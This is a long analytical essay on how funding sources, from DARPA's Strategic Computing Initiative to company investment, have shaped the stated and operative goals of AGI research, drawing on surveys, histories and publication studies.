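# How Purposes and Funding Shape the Goals of AGI Development

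## What AGI means, who pays for it, and how money can change a research goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Engineers build narrow AI, by contrast, for one task or a few. IBM's Deep Blue could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else. Several of the best-funded technology companies say they aim to build AGI, and universities, governments and military research agencies have also funded work towards it. These funders do not all want the same thing, but the amount they spend is not enough to show whether their aims change what researchers try to build. Definitions matter to this question because people have defined AGI in ways that suit quite different purposes.

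### Three definitions

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. He used it to mean AI that rivals the human brain and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where they would otherwise need a human mind. The earliest definition therefore already included uses for two likely customers, industry and the military.

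OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures AGI by work that people would pay for, so an investor can easily see what there would be to sell. OpenAI also says that AGI should benefit all of humanity and that it expects to need "substantial resources" to achieve this. Morris and colleagues object that the definition leaves out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence. They also point out that a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it, so a ban on its use could keep a capable system from qualifying as AGI. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restates the mission without defining AGI.

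No buyer is visible in the work of Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs, robots and programs alike, and they boiled down ten expert definitions of human intelligence to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent, written π, acts in an environment μ, which sends back observations and a reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments have a small K. The agent's universal intelligence is

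$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed bound. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight.

In an invented example, a simple environment might have K = 3 and a chess-like one K = 10. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing in the simple environment scores 1/1024, or about 0.001. A crude learner that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and nothing at chess scores 0.5/8, or about 0.06, which is some sixty times as much. Nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Hutter accept that their definition still has to be turned into a practical test.

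The formula doesn't specify a purpose. Whoever writes the reward signal decides what the agent is for, so a weapons agency and a hospital could both adopt the formula unchanged. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, consider this a fault. In their view, any concept of intelligence contains judgements about which abilities are desirable, and a purely technical definition keeps people from examining those judgements. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, which gives simple environments more weight in the formula. The chess specialist might score higher if the environments were weighted differently.

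Morris and colleagues wrote for people who have to compare AI systems, assess their risks or regulate them. They judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works, and do not require a robot body. A system qualifies if it could do the work, even if nobody has deployed it. Their scale combines breadth, the range of tasks a system can do, with depth, how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. To be rated general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks.

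| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Earlier idea of AGI that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | The 2023 claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that the best language models were already AGI |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg's machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
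| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's economic definition |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | Superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work |

In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging", but called the ratings approximate because there was no standard set of tasks. A follow-up from Google researchers, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. The choice of level matters when money depends on reaching AGI. A contract that pays out at "Competent" requires a machine that matches the median skilled adult, while one that pays out at OpenAI's threshold requires a machine that matches the top 1%.

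### Stated and operative goals

An outsider can learn little from an organisation's definition of AGI about how it is spending its money this year. A stated goal is what an organisation says its research is for in a charter, filing, plan or funding call (a funder's published invitation to propose research). An operative goal is the aim that best explains how the organisation actually divides its money, staff and compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models).

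A hypothetical laboratory's charter commits it to AI for neglected tropical diseases. The laboratory spends $8 million of its $100 million budget on disease work and $70 million on a coding assistant that it sells by subscription. When computers run short, the disease team waits. Subscription income explains these choices better than tropical medicine does, so income is the operative goal. The director might reasonably answer that the assistant pays for the disease work. Outsiders can check this, because the disease team should then get more money and computers when subscriptions have a good year. If three good years bring no such increase, the director's answer is hard to believe.

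In real cases, a company's aim is usually harder to identify. Altman concedes that buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue looks weird, and he explains it by a belief in a future of universal prosperity. That may be his reason, but a company that wanted only to outgrow its competitors would also buy compute ahead of revenue, so the purchases don't show which aim is behind them. Decisions that sacrifice one aim for the other are much better evidence, such as giving up a profitable product for the sake of the company's mission.

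### Five ways for a payer to change a goal

The most direct way for funders to change a field's research goals is to choose which projects to fund. A funder who backs ten proposals out of a hundred can shift a whole field without changing any researcher's mind, because the ten funded projects hire people while many of the other ninety shrink or close. The best evidence of this effect would come from comparing applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off with those who narrowly cleared it. Both groups wanted similar things when they applied, so if their work differs five years later, the money is the likely reason. A list of projects that ended proves little by itself, since projects also end when their leaders retire or take other jobs.

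Money can also draw researchers to a new topic. To detect this, one would look at how applicants' publications changed after a funding call appeared and compare them with those of similar researchers who never applied. However, applicants can easily describe last year's project in this year's vocabulary. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) found 39 projects that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no work on it, and they raise the possibility that some used the term to attract attention. Titles and abstracts are therefore weak evidence of a change in research compared with new methods, equipment and hires.

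A sponsor can steer a project without changing its stated goal by defining success through a milestone or a benchmark (a standard test on which developers compare scores). Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks even though the scores are a poor guide to performance in real use. They argue that the practice lasts because researchers gain reputation and money from it. If sponsors steer projects this way, staff and progress should concentrate on the measured task after the sponsor announces the measure, while neighbouring tasks stand still.

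Whoever controls compute can shape research without expressing an opinion about it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery. Chips suited to doing many calculations in parallel happened to be available, and this was key to the revival in the 2010s of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. When a cloud company or government allocates computing time deliberately, its records would show which teams got time, which teams waited, and whether the order changed when the supplier's interests did.

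A funder's threat to leave is the hardest kind of influence to document, because a funder whose threat works never has to act on it. To outsiders, the laboratory seems to have changed its goals on its own. Researchers may even drop a line of work because they expect the funder to object, before the funder has said anything. Letters, board minutes and testimony from people who were present could show that the funder made a threat. A budget that depends on one source shows only how much the laboratory would lose if that funder left.

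### When funders choose people who already agree

Funders usually choose people whose aims they like, so those aims will be more common among funded projects even if the money changed nobody's mind. Suppose that 20 of 100 laboratories want to build autonomous military systems, and a defence agency funds 15 laboratories, including 12 of those 20. Even if no laboratory changes its aim, somebody who surveys the field a year later will find the military aim in 80 per cent of the funded laboratories and about 9 per cent of the others, and could mistake the difference for strong influence by the funder.

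Selection can still matter a great deal. If the 15 laboratories grow, more of the field's work becomes military. But a claim that the agency changed these researchers' goals needs different evidence from a claim that it decided which researchers would prosper. Records of what researchers wanted before they were funded help most, along with observations of what they do after a funder closes a programme for reasons unrelated to them.

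Individual careers are usually poor evidence of how funding changes research goals. Legg wrote the purpose-free measure of 2007 while at a research institute in Switzerland, and he also co-wrote Google DeepMind's graded scale of 2023. The difference might be explained by his employer's need for a usable measure, or by sixteen years of progress in which machines began to do things worth grading. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases in which incentives or luck lead a field to adopt goals that lack scientific or social merit, and they give OpenAI's economic definition as an example. Their argument rests on cases and does not measure how much any funder changed any researcher's goals.

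### The field in 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues tried to list every AGI project in the world for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to humanity as a whole. They searched publications, project websites, company databases and code repositories, and counted a project as active if it had any public update between 2018 and 2020. They excluded ordinary deep-learning work unless the people doing it said they were trying to build AGI. They found 72 projects, compared with 70 that they could identify in retrospect for 2017.

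The survey counted only goals that a project or its members stated explicitly. It ignored context and anything the parent company had said, and a project could have several goals. Thirty-eight projects stated humanitarian goals, and 26 stated intellectual ones, meaning knowledge or the achievement itself. Five wanted to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, three named natural ecosystems, and three named animals. Eighteen made no statement that could be coded as a goal.

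Only three of the 72 projects in 2020 named profit as a goal, although 45 were in for-profit corporations, and 26 of those 45 stated humanitarian goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues caution that more companies may have wanted profit than admitted to it, though three rejected it outright, and a company can also sell AGI as a means to some other end. The counts are therefore good evidence of the goals that projects stated, but almost none of the goals that guided their work.

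The survey used a broader standard for military ties, counting any military funding or collaboration, even on work unrelated to AGI. Nine projects had such ties, two had none, and the public record was inconclusive for the other 61. Most ties involved basic research with no specified application, often funded by US agencies such as DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The main exceptions were Cyc, which had worked on terrorism analysis for US defence agencies, and Soar, whose affiliated company advertised tactical applications. One of the two projects without military ties, Europe's Human Brain Project, received European Union funding that restricted it to civil purposes, although researchers who wanted to do military work would have been unlikely to join anyway.

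Eight of the nine projects with military ties stated intellectual goals, and Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that these goals came mainly from the projects and their host institutions, with little pressure from the militaries. That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Academic projects tended to state intellectual goals anyway. Twelve of the 15 did, which works out to all six with a military tie and six of the nine without a known one. The agencies may have left academics alone, or they may have picked academics who were already doing basic science. A count at a single date cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the numbers are very small.

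The list also counts a hobbyist's side project the same as DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. Of the 72 projects, 53 had about 15 full-time staff or fewer. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. The number of academic projects had already fallen from 21 to 15 since 2017, while the number in private corporations had risen from 32 to 39.

AGI development has since shifted much further towards large companies. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) writes that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out specifically to develop it, and that Meta and Microsoft now follow similar paths. Neither Anthropic nor xAI is among the 72 projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues identified. Their survey found no public sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic ends. Aguirre claims that governments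 now privately regard AGI as a possible military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons, but outsiders can hardly check this claim.

### The scale of the money

In March 2025, Aguirre estimated that companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. He compared the people and money devoted to advancing AI with a dozen Manhattan Projects. His figure covers techniques and technologies for advancing AI's capabilities in general, so it is much broader than spending on AGI.

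Military and civilian public money is harder to compare with company spending. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded military ties as present, absent or unknown, but did not record amounts. They also noted government funding for medicine and economic development, so a project without a military tie could still depend on the state. Their nine projects cannot be used to calculate the military share of today's total. Any comparison would also have to cover the same kinds of spending, because a company's data-centre spending covers serving customers as well as training new models, and a defence budget for AI may buy finished equipment as well as research.

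Aguirre thinks the companies are investing in the hope of capturing a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion in annual economic output by automating human labour.

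## US military funding of AI research, from Strategic Computing to today's funding calls

Long before companies invested heavily in AI, the US military paid for most American AI research, though the idea of thinking machines did not come from the military. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop that launched the field, and firms such as IBM paid their own staff to attend, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing. In their grant proposal, the organisers had already conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. The Air Force did pay for almost all the work on Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that many people regard as the first successful AI program. DARPA, then called ARPA, opened a computing office in 1962 and provided the bulk of the country's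 support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

### Open-ended grants and the Mansfield Amendment

DARPA's computing office gave most of its early money to a few universities, mainly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and attached few conditions. Allen Newell, who worked on AI at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that he gave the agency only a rough idea of his plans and that he and his colleagues spent the money as they saw fit. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports his account. DARPA commissioned this history but withdrew its support before the book was finished, and it never gave Roland and Shiman the full access to its records that it had promised.

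The office's first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, had a military argument for AI, which he thought was a key to better command-and-control systems. But he gave researchers plenty of freedom. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Licklider had worked on the proposal with a former MIT colleague, apparently reviewed it alone, and later returned to MIT to run the project. The office also tended to recruit its managers from among the researchers it funded. Because the same circle of people awarded and received the grants, it is hard to say whose goals the money served.

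Congress disrupted this arrangement during the Vietnam War. Senator Mike Mansfield attached a provision to the defence spending law for 1970. According to the National Research Council, it limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions, while Roland and Shiman describe it as a ban on basic research. Mansfield thought that civilian agencies, especially the National Science Foundation, should pay for the rest. Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

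Larry Roberts, who ran the computing office at the time, remembered a lot of extra paperwork, and submissions to Congress that stressed AI's possible impact over its theory. He said he had also changed what the office funded, taking on more development work relative to research to get a mix he could defend.

The share of the office's budget spent on basic research also fell, from all of it in the 1960s to about 60 per cent by the early 1970s and 42 per cent in the 1980 budget. The timing of the first drop fits the amendment, although Roland and Shiman also connect it with attempts to turn paper studies into applications. The second drop came years after the repeal, largely under George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. He wanted every proposer to say what would count as success and which milestones would show progress. When a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job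 was to get money to good people without asking questions, he called that irresponsible.

The National Research Council considers the amendment the most important outside cause of the shift towards applied AI research, but it names others. Roberts had given AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which exposed the work to more scrutiny. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI that led the Defense Department to set up its own review, and DARPA then moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed to building a robot called Shakey, but AI funding for MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford hardly shrank. The amendment lasted only about a year and can't explain all of this. It probably gave officials who already wanted practical results a standard to cite, and Heilmeier might well have demanded such results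 without it.

Demands for measurable results could also end a line of research for questionable reasons. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that understand speech. He wanted them to handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers reduced the target to 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a few people on a restricted subject. Five years later, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed. The agency dropped the planned second phase, while IBM and others continued their speech research. When DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

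### The plan for Strategic Computing

DARPA resumed its speech research as part of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The programme began as an attempt to restore researchers' funding. The federal government had paid for about two-thirds of the country's computer research in the 1950s, but only 15 per cent by 1979, when Robert Kahn took over DARPA's computing office. Kahn wanted to rebuild support, particularly for basic research, and Roland and Shiman write that he conceived Strategic Computing as "a source of patronage for his professional family".

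Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme to develop supercomputers and AI, provided the political argument for the spending after it was unveiled in the autumn of 1981. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed that the Japanese mainly wanted machines that could translate languages, and came to think the project was no major threat to the United States, but it was still very useful for getting money from Congress. Others were sincerely alarmed, including Michael Dertouzos, director of MIT's computer science laboratory, who wrote to the presidents of computer companies and went to see the Pentagon's science advisers. In his written proposal of September 1982, Kahn gave competition with Japan as the reason for the spending and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". The Fifth Generation project helps explain why the money came when it did, at a time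 when the Reagan administration was also rapidly expanding the defence budget. It explains much less about what Kahn wanted, since he had been seeking more research money since 1979.

Kahn asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years for microelectronics, supercomputers and AI. He wanted researchers to first build general capabilities, such as understanding speech or interpreting images, that others could later adapt to particular jobs, such as helping a pilot. He expected only one or two of these military uses to make much progress within the six years.

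Cooper wanted the plan to include military uses from the start, with target dates and milestones. He had heard on Capitol Hill that getting hundreds of millions of new dollars would require a clear and hard-hitting proposal. Kahn objected that nobody could predict the results of frontier research, and he liked to compare the demand to asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they left. Cooper got his way. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, it was Cooper who sold the programme in Washington, largely because he was willing to name specific applications.

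DARPA chose one application for each of three armed services: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, a pilot's assistant for the Air Force, and a battle management system for the Navy. These applications were meant to drive the rest of the research. The vehicle, for example, would need vision software, which would need faster computers, which would need better chips. Kahn drew the programme as a pyramid with chip-making at the bottom and machine intelligence at the top. Roland and Shiman describe the intended machines as able to "see, hear, speak, and think like a human", so the stated goal was close to what people now call AGI, and the military applications were partly a way to fund it.

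The National Research Council reports federal AI funding with and without Strategic Computing, and the difference between the two gives the programme's own share.

| Federal AI research funding ($ million) | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 81.5 | 86 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 54.5 | 73 |
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 116 | 115 |
| Total | 105.6 | 252 | 274 |

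Money for basic research nearly doubled in four years, while its share of the total fell from 42 to 31 per cent. Officials could have cited the growth as proof of generous support for basic science, and researchers could have cited the falling share to complain that the military was pushing AI towards applications. The line between basic and applied research is also a bit unreliable. Officials budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied research, and the National Research Council warns that such categories are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. It is harder to dispute who received the money. About 60 per cent of Strategic Computing's funding went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 prime contractors for software or AI were established defence firms.

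### From machine intelligence to fast computers

Strategic Computing never produced the machine intelligence it had promised. Contractors on its major projects had trouble meeting their well-publicised milestones, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into a larger system.

Of the three showcase projects, the autonomous vehicle probably had the most lasting influence. It met some of its goals for navigating on land, and later driverless cars used a similar combination of video cameras, laser scanners and inertial navigation. The National Research Council mentions the contractors' difficulties with the pilot's assistant and the battle-management system, but no finished product. Some of the more useful results came from outside these projects. Dragon Systems, a small company founded by two former Carnegie Mellon students, won the first of a series of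 DARPA speech contracts in 1986, and in 1997 it began selling dictation software with a 23,000-word vocabulary. DARPA also funded a logistics-planning program called DART, which the military used in the 1991 Gulf War.

By the late 1980s AI had disappointed many of its backers. Companies that had bought expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem, often found that a small change in knowledge or practice made the programs useless. General-purpose workstations undercut the expensive computers that start-ups had built for AI. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, did not think AI was the next major advance, and he cut its funding. The National Research Council's figures stop in 1988, too early to show how large the cuts were.

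DARPA's managers dropped the parts of Strategic Computing that had done badly and regrouped the successful ones under the name "high performance computing". They replaced the goal of machine intelligence with "grand challenges", such as modelling the weather. Roland and Shiman say that the strategy and even the tactics stayed the same. DARPA changed both its stated goal and its spending, but I doubt that military needs were the main reason, since predicting the weather is no more military than driving an unmanned vehicle across country. DARPA's work on faster processors was succeeding while its work on thinking machines was not, and that seems enough to explain the change.

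### How yearly tests changed language research

DARPA continued to favor measurable progress after Strategic Computing ended. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Senior and retired professors remembered a time when the field was small and DARPA handed out "patient money" without requiring deliverables or even a statement of work. Researchers showed each other toy demonstrations and were impressed when a machine did something no machine had done before.

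Then the field took up benchmarks. In 1993 researchers released the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated sentences, and teams began competing to raise their scores on it. One interviewee credited DARPA's part in the change to Anthony Tether, who became its director in 2001. The interviewee said DARPA had previously paid for crazy ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but Tether wanted to see metrics every year. Others credited the programme managers Charles Wayne and J. Allen Sears, and a published tribute to Wayne dates the shift in DARPA's priorities to the mid-1980s. That earlier date fits the speech tests of 1984 better than the account crediting Tether does.

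The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this was good for the field. Some regretted that funders had neglected ideas that did not score well immediately, and blamed this for neural networks being sidelined until 2011. Others said that comparing results had brought people together and helped the field give up elegant methods that worked badly. The National Research Council reports a similar trade-off in speech recognition, where annual evaluations spread the best techniques quickly but may have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried.

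The change affected what researchers were trying to do. One interviewee said that the immediate goal of a typical paper had become another 2 per cent on the benchmark. How much DARPA caused this is less clear, but it seems to have reinforced a habit that researchers had their own reasons to adopt. Statistical methods, which are easy to score, were replacing hand-written rules at about the same time. The field was also growing fast, from 715 publishing authors in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and people could no longer judge work by knowing everyone who did it.

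Gururaja and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of their interviewees worked at Western institutions and had succeeded in the field. The sample excludes people who left because they disliked the new culture or lost their funding. The researchers used publication counts to check that the changes had happened, but those counts don't show what caused them.

### Military relevance in "basic research"

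Two members of that team later studied what the Defense Department asks university researchers to do. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, started with 46,175 funding calls from a public database covering the whole federal government. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department and discarded all non-PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. The discarded Word files were mostly instructions and templates.

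They made the documents searchable and grouped nearly identical titles to find programmes that the department reissues every year. They also built a topic model, which sorts passages into themes by the words that tend to occur together. They used these tools to find documents worth reading closely. They do not count how often the patterns they describe occur, and they call their findings indicative. They are open critics of US militarism, so their examples may not be typical, though this is no reason to doubt their quotations.

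Some US military calls for "basic research" tie the work to military aims. The Defense Department's 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited ambitious "blue sky" research with no specific application or product in mind. But it also required the work to be "related to long-term national security needs", and one of the fellowship's stated aims was to train students for the defence workforce. The Army Research Office, in a programme for historically Black colleges, sought research on sensing with lasers and suggested that artillery crews could use it for targeting. Another basic-research call was for an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

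These calls make the label look less reassuring than it did in the survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues. But a mathematician can easily add a sentence about national security to a proposal and then do the same mathematics as before. Widder and colleagues argue that writing such proposals trains researchers to think about problems as the department does. That is plausible, but they did not follow any researchers to see whether it happened.

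Basic and applied research together made up less than a tenth of the Defense Department's spending on research and development in 2022, and basic research got about a third as much as applied. The department requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development, testing and evaluation for 2024. Soon afterwards, Aguirre put companies' yearly investment in AI at hundreds of billions. Military money can still matter a great deal to a particular university. Carnegie Mellon, for example, gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the department.

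### From rejecting deep learning to expecting it

Widder and colleagues also followed three basic-research programmes over time, one of them for social scientists. They noticed that officials often praise a method and then point out one small problem, which is the one the military needs solved. In 2011, for example, officials wrote that game theory described "emotionless geniuses" and asked for versions that could handle deception. In 2021, officials praised the success of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error) at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems.

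Officials were at first far less encouraging about deep learning. In 2017 and 2018 they wrote of its "crippling fragility" and implied that it needed too much data to be realistic for controlling military systems. Several calls barred applicants from using it. By 2020 their tone had changed. In one call that year, they cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads as evidence for machine learning, although no such car had got beyond limited trials. They also conceded in that call that tiny disturbances could easily defeat deep learning. In a 2021 call, they predicted without giving a source that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. Widder and colleagues conclude that officials had come to see AI as inevitable while still describing its flaws. The change was probably less abrupt than Widder and colleagues suggest, since a 2017 call had already mentioned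 deep learning as a way to analyse networks.

AI also spread into funding calls on other subjects. In 2016 the neuroscience section of the Vannevar Bush fellowship call focused on helping soldiers cope with sleep deprivation and information overload, and on brain-machine interfaces for recovery from brain injuries. In later years, officials wanted brain research to inspire new AI and the interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems. The 2023 call suggested that neuroscience might help researchers "make giant steps towards general AI". This is a stated interest in something like AGI, but it is one phrase in a broad programme and doesn't show how much money followed.

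DARPA's calls for battlefield technology were more specific, and some resembled Strategic Computing. In 2010 the agency wanted a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognise actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and predict what would happen next. By 2022 it was asking for software that would learn to analyse images and video by working with a human partner. In 2019 another DARPA office sought technology to give US forces "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". The military purpose of that call was obvious, whereas a researcher could take a Vannevar Bush fellowship without thinking much about weapons.

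### Who influenced whom

A funding call shows what an agency hopes to buy, but not who applied, who won or what the winners did with the money. Widder and colleagues did not study awards, and they say that investigating contracts would deepen their work.

The hopes expressed in military funding calls often came from universities, and methods tended to appear in the calls after academics had made them popular. In successive versions of one 2013 social-science call, officials changed the phrase "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then in fashion. A 2024 topic dealt entirely with generative adversarial networks, which researchers had invented ten years earlier. Widder and colleagues accept that influence runs both ways, describing the military and universities as enlisting each other. In 1982, Kahn had similarly written his colleagues' interests into a defence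 programme.

The history of deep learning is a rough test of the military's power over AI research. University researchers adopted the method more widely even though military funding calls in 2017 and 2018 had warned about it. Gururaja and colleagues found that in 2021 nearly 47 per cent of the papers in the main archive of language research cited BERT, a single deep-learning model. The test is imperfect, because the warnings came from a few programmes and other military offices may have been funding deep learning at the time. Still, the officials who changed their minds around 2020 seem to have been following the field.

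The interviewees who blamed funders for holding back neural networks before 2011 were describing a period when academics had fewer other sources of money. By 2017 companies were paying for much of the work on deep learning, so a military official's doubts mattered less. Military funders probably have the most influence when researchers cannot easily get money elsewhere, which would also explain why Heilmeier could force changes on AI laboratories in the 1970s.

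Universities also have their own reasons to describe their work in military terms. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading American research universities, has published an article promoting university research as the basis for AI now used on the battlefield. Such articles may help protect research budgets in Congress, as might a paragraph about national security in a grant proposal.

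## What publication and grant records show about funding and research direction

The military funding calls that Widder and colleagues read show what officials hoped researchers would do. Publications are better evidence of what researchers did, and several teams have used them to estimate how much AI research comes from companies and whether it differs from research done elsewhere. Most of their data end between 2019 and 2023, so they show how companies came to dominate large-scale AI research but are out of date on the field in 2026.

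None of these studies can show that company money changed anyone's research. Economists have come closer in biomedicine and other university sciences, where grant records let them compare similar scientists who had different chances of getting money.

### Industry's share of AI research

Companies look like minor contributors to AI research when measured by number of papers. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) identified the AI papers among the 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a site for sharing work before peer review. Companies made up about 10 per cent of the institutions taking part in AI papers, ten times their share in other subjects, but universities were the most active group. The 15 most active companies took part in almost 60 per cent of AI papers in the mid-2000s, when there were very few papers, and in about 25 per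 cent between 2015 and 2019.

Companies look far more important if one counts large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that industry-only teams have dominated the training of large-scale models since 2017 and trained about 81 per cent of them in 2022. Chinese research organisations trained a notable share of the rest. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) covers 173 language and vision models with at least 1,000 citations each. Universities produced most of the best-performing models around 2012, but industry teams proposed 25 of them in 2022.

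The title of a 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson refers to "the growing influence of industry." *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) credits Ahmed with finding that companies produced all ten of the largest models in 2023. It also links companies' heavy presence at the main AI conferences to a "brain drain" from universities.

Cost explains much of the difference between the two counts. The compute behind large AI experiments grew more than 300,000-fold in about a decade, according to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), while universities' share of the most compute-intensive results steadily fell. In early 2022, the largest freely downloadable language models were a tenth to a hundredth the size of the companies' own. Universities also lack staff who can run big clusters of chips. But *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* points out that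 much academic research needs less compute, so universities' absence from the list of large models partly reflects what academics want to study.

Companies also get more citations per paper. In Klinger and colleagues' data, papers with a company among their institutions averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers. The company papers still had about twice as many after adjusting for year, number of institutions and topic. Citations show that other researchers noticed the work, but not that they changed their plans because of it.

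### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger and colleagues examined whether AI researchers were converging on deep learning at the expense of other methods. They ran a topic model on the papers' abstracts, which produced 750 topics, and removed 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret. They then measured the diversity of the remaining topics in three ways.

An invented field with four topics illustrates how these measures differ. In one year each topic has 25 per cent of the papers. Some years later one topic has 85 per cent and the others have 5 per cent each. The first measure, balance, depends on how evenly the papers are spread across topics. One version adds up the squared shares, and the total rises from 0.25 to 0.73, indicating more concentration. The second measure, Weitzman's, adds up how different the topics are from each other and ignores their size, so it does not change.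 The third, the Rao-Stirling index, uses both the topics' shares and the differences between them. It is high when large shares of the papers are in topics that rarely occur together.

On the first and third measures, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 but stopped diversifying around 2017. Klinger and colleagues found roughly the same pattern when they used a different definition of AI, a different topic model, or a sample of 1,000 papers from each year. Weitzman's measure showed a different pattern. Some versions of the analysis show a decline in diversity in the last years, but most of the evidence indicates that diversity stopped growing, which is a weaker finding than the word "narrowing" in the title suggests.

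Work on minority topics can also grow while relative diversity stalls. The field was growing so fast that 60 per cent of its papers dated from after 2018. If a topic goes from 5 per cent of 1,000 papers to 2 per cent of 10,000, its share falls by more than half, but its papers increase from 50 to 200. Klinger and colleagues accept that their measures may therefore understate the range of ideas, and that some of the lost diversity may have been of little value, for instance if academics had kept using old methods out of inertia.

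The comparison with companies used thirty random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015. Papers involving companies were less diverse on every version of every measure. Companies did relatively more work on language, image recognition, advertising, recommendation systems and the hardware for deep learning. Researchers outside companies did relatively more on medical imaging, epidemics, law and ethics. They also did relatively more on self-driving vehicles, which is surprising given how much companies were spending on them.

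The result is much less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues tested whether companies were narrower than other organisations that published about as much, using 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each. Companies were narrower in 15 of the 18 versions of the test, but the difference was statistically clear (a t-value beyond about 2) in only five. Nine versions also gave each organisation its own baseline, which ordinarily can't be separated from the effect of being a company because an organisation's type stays the same from year to year. The difference was clear in two of the other nine versions.

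The organisations with the narrowest research included Google, Microsoft, MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, although the margins of error were wide. The four universities are also among those that collaborate most with companies. Companies may have drawn them towards deep learning, or may have sought out universities that already did it well.

### What highly cited papers value

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and noted which values each one appealed to. They were looking for what researchers think their work is good for, which a topic model can't show. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022) summarises the study, and Birhane gives the results in her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

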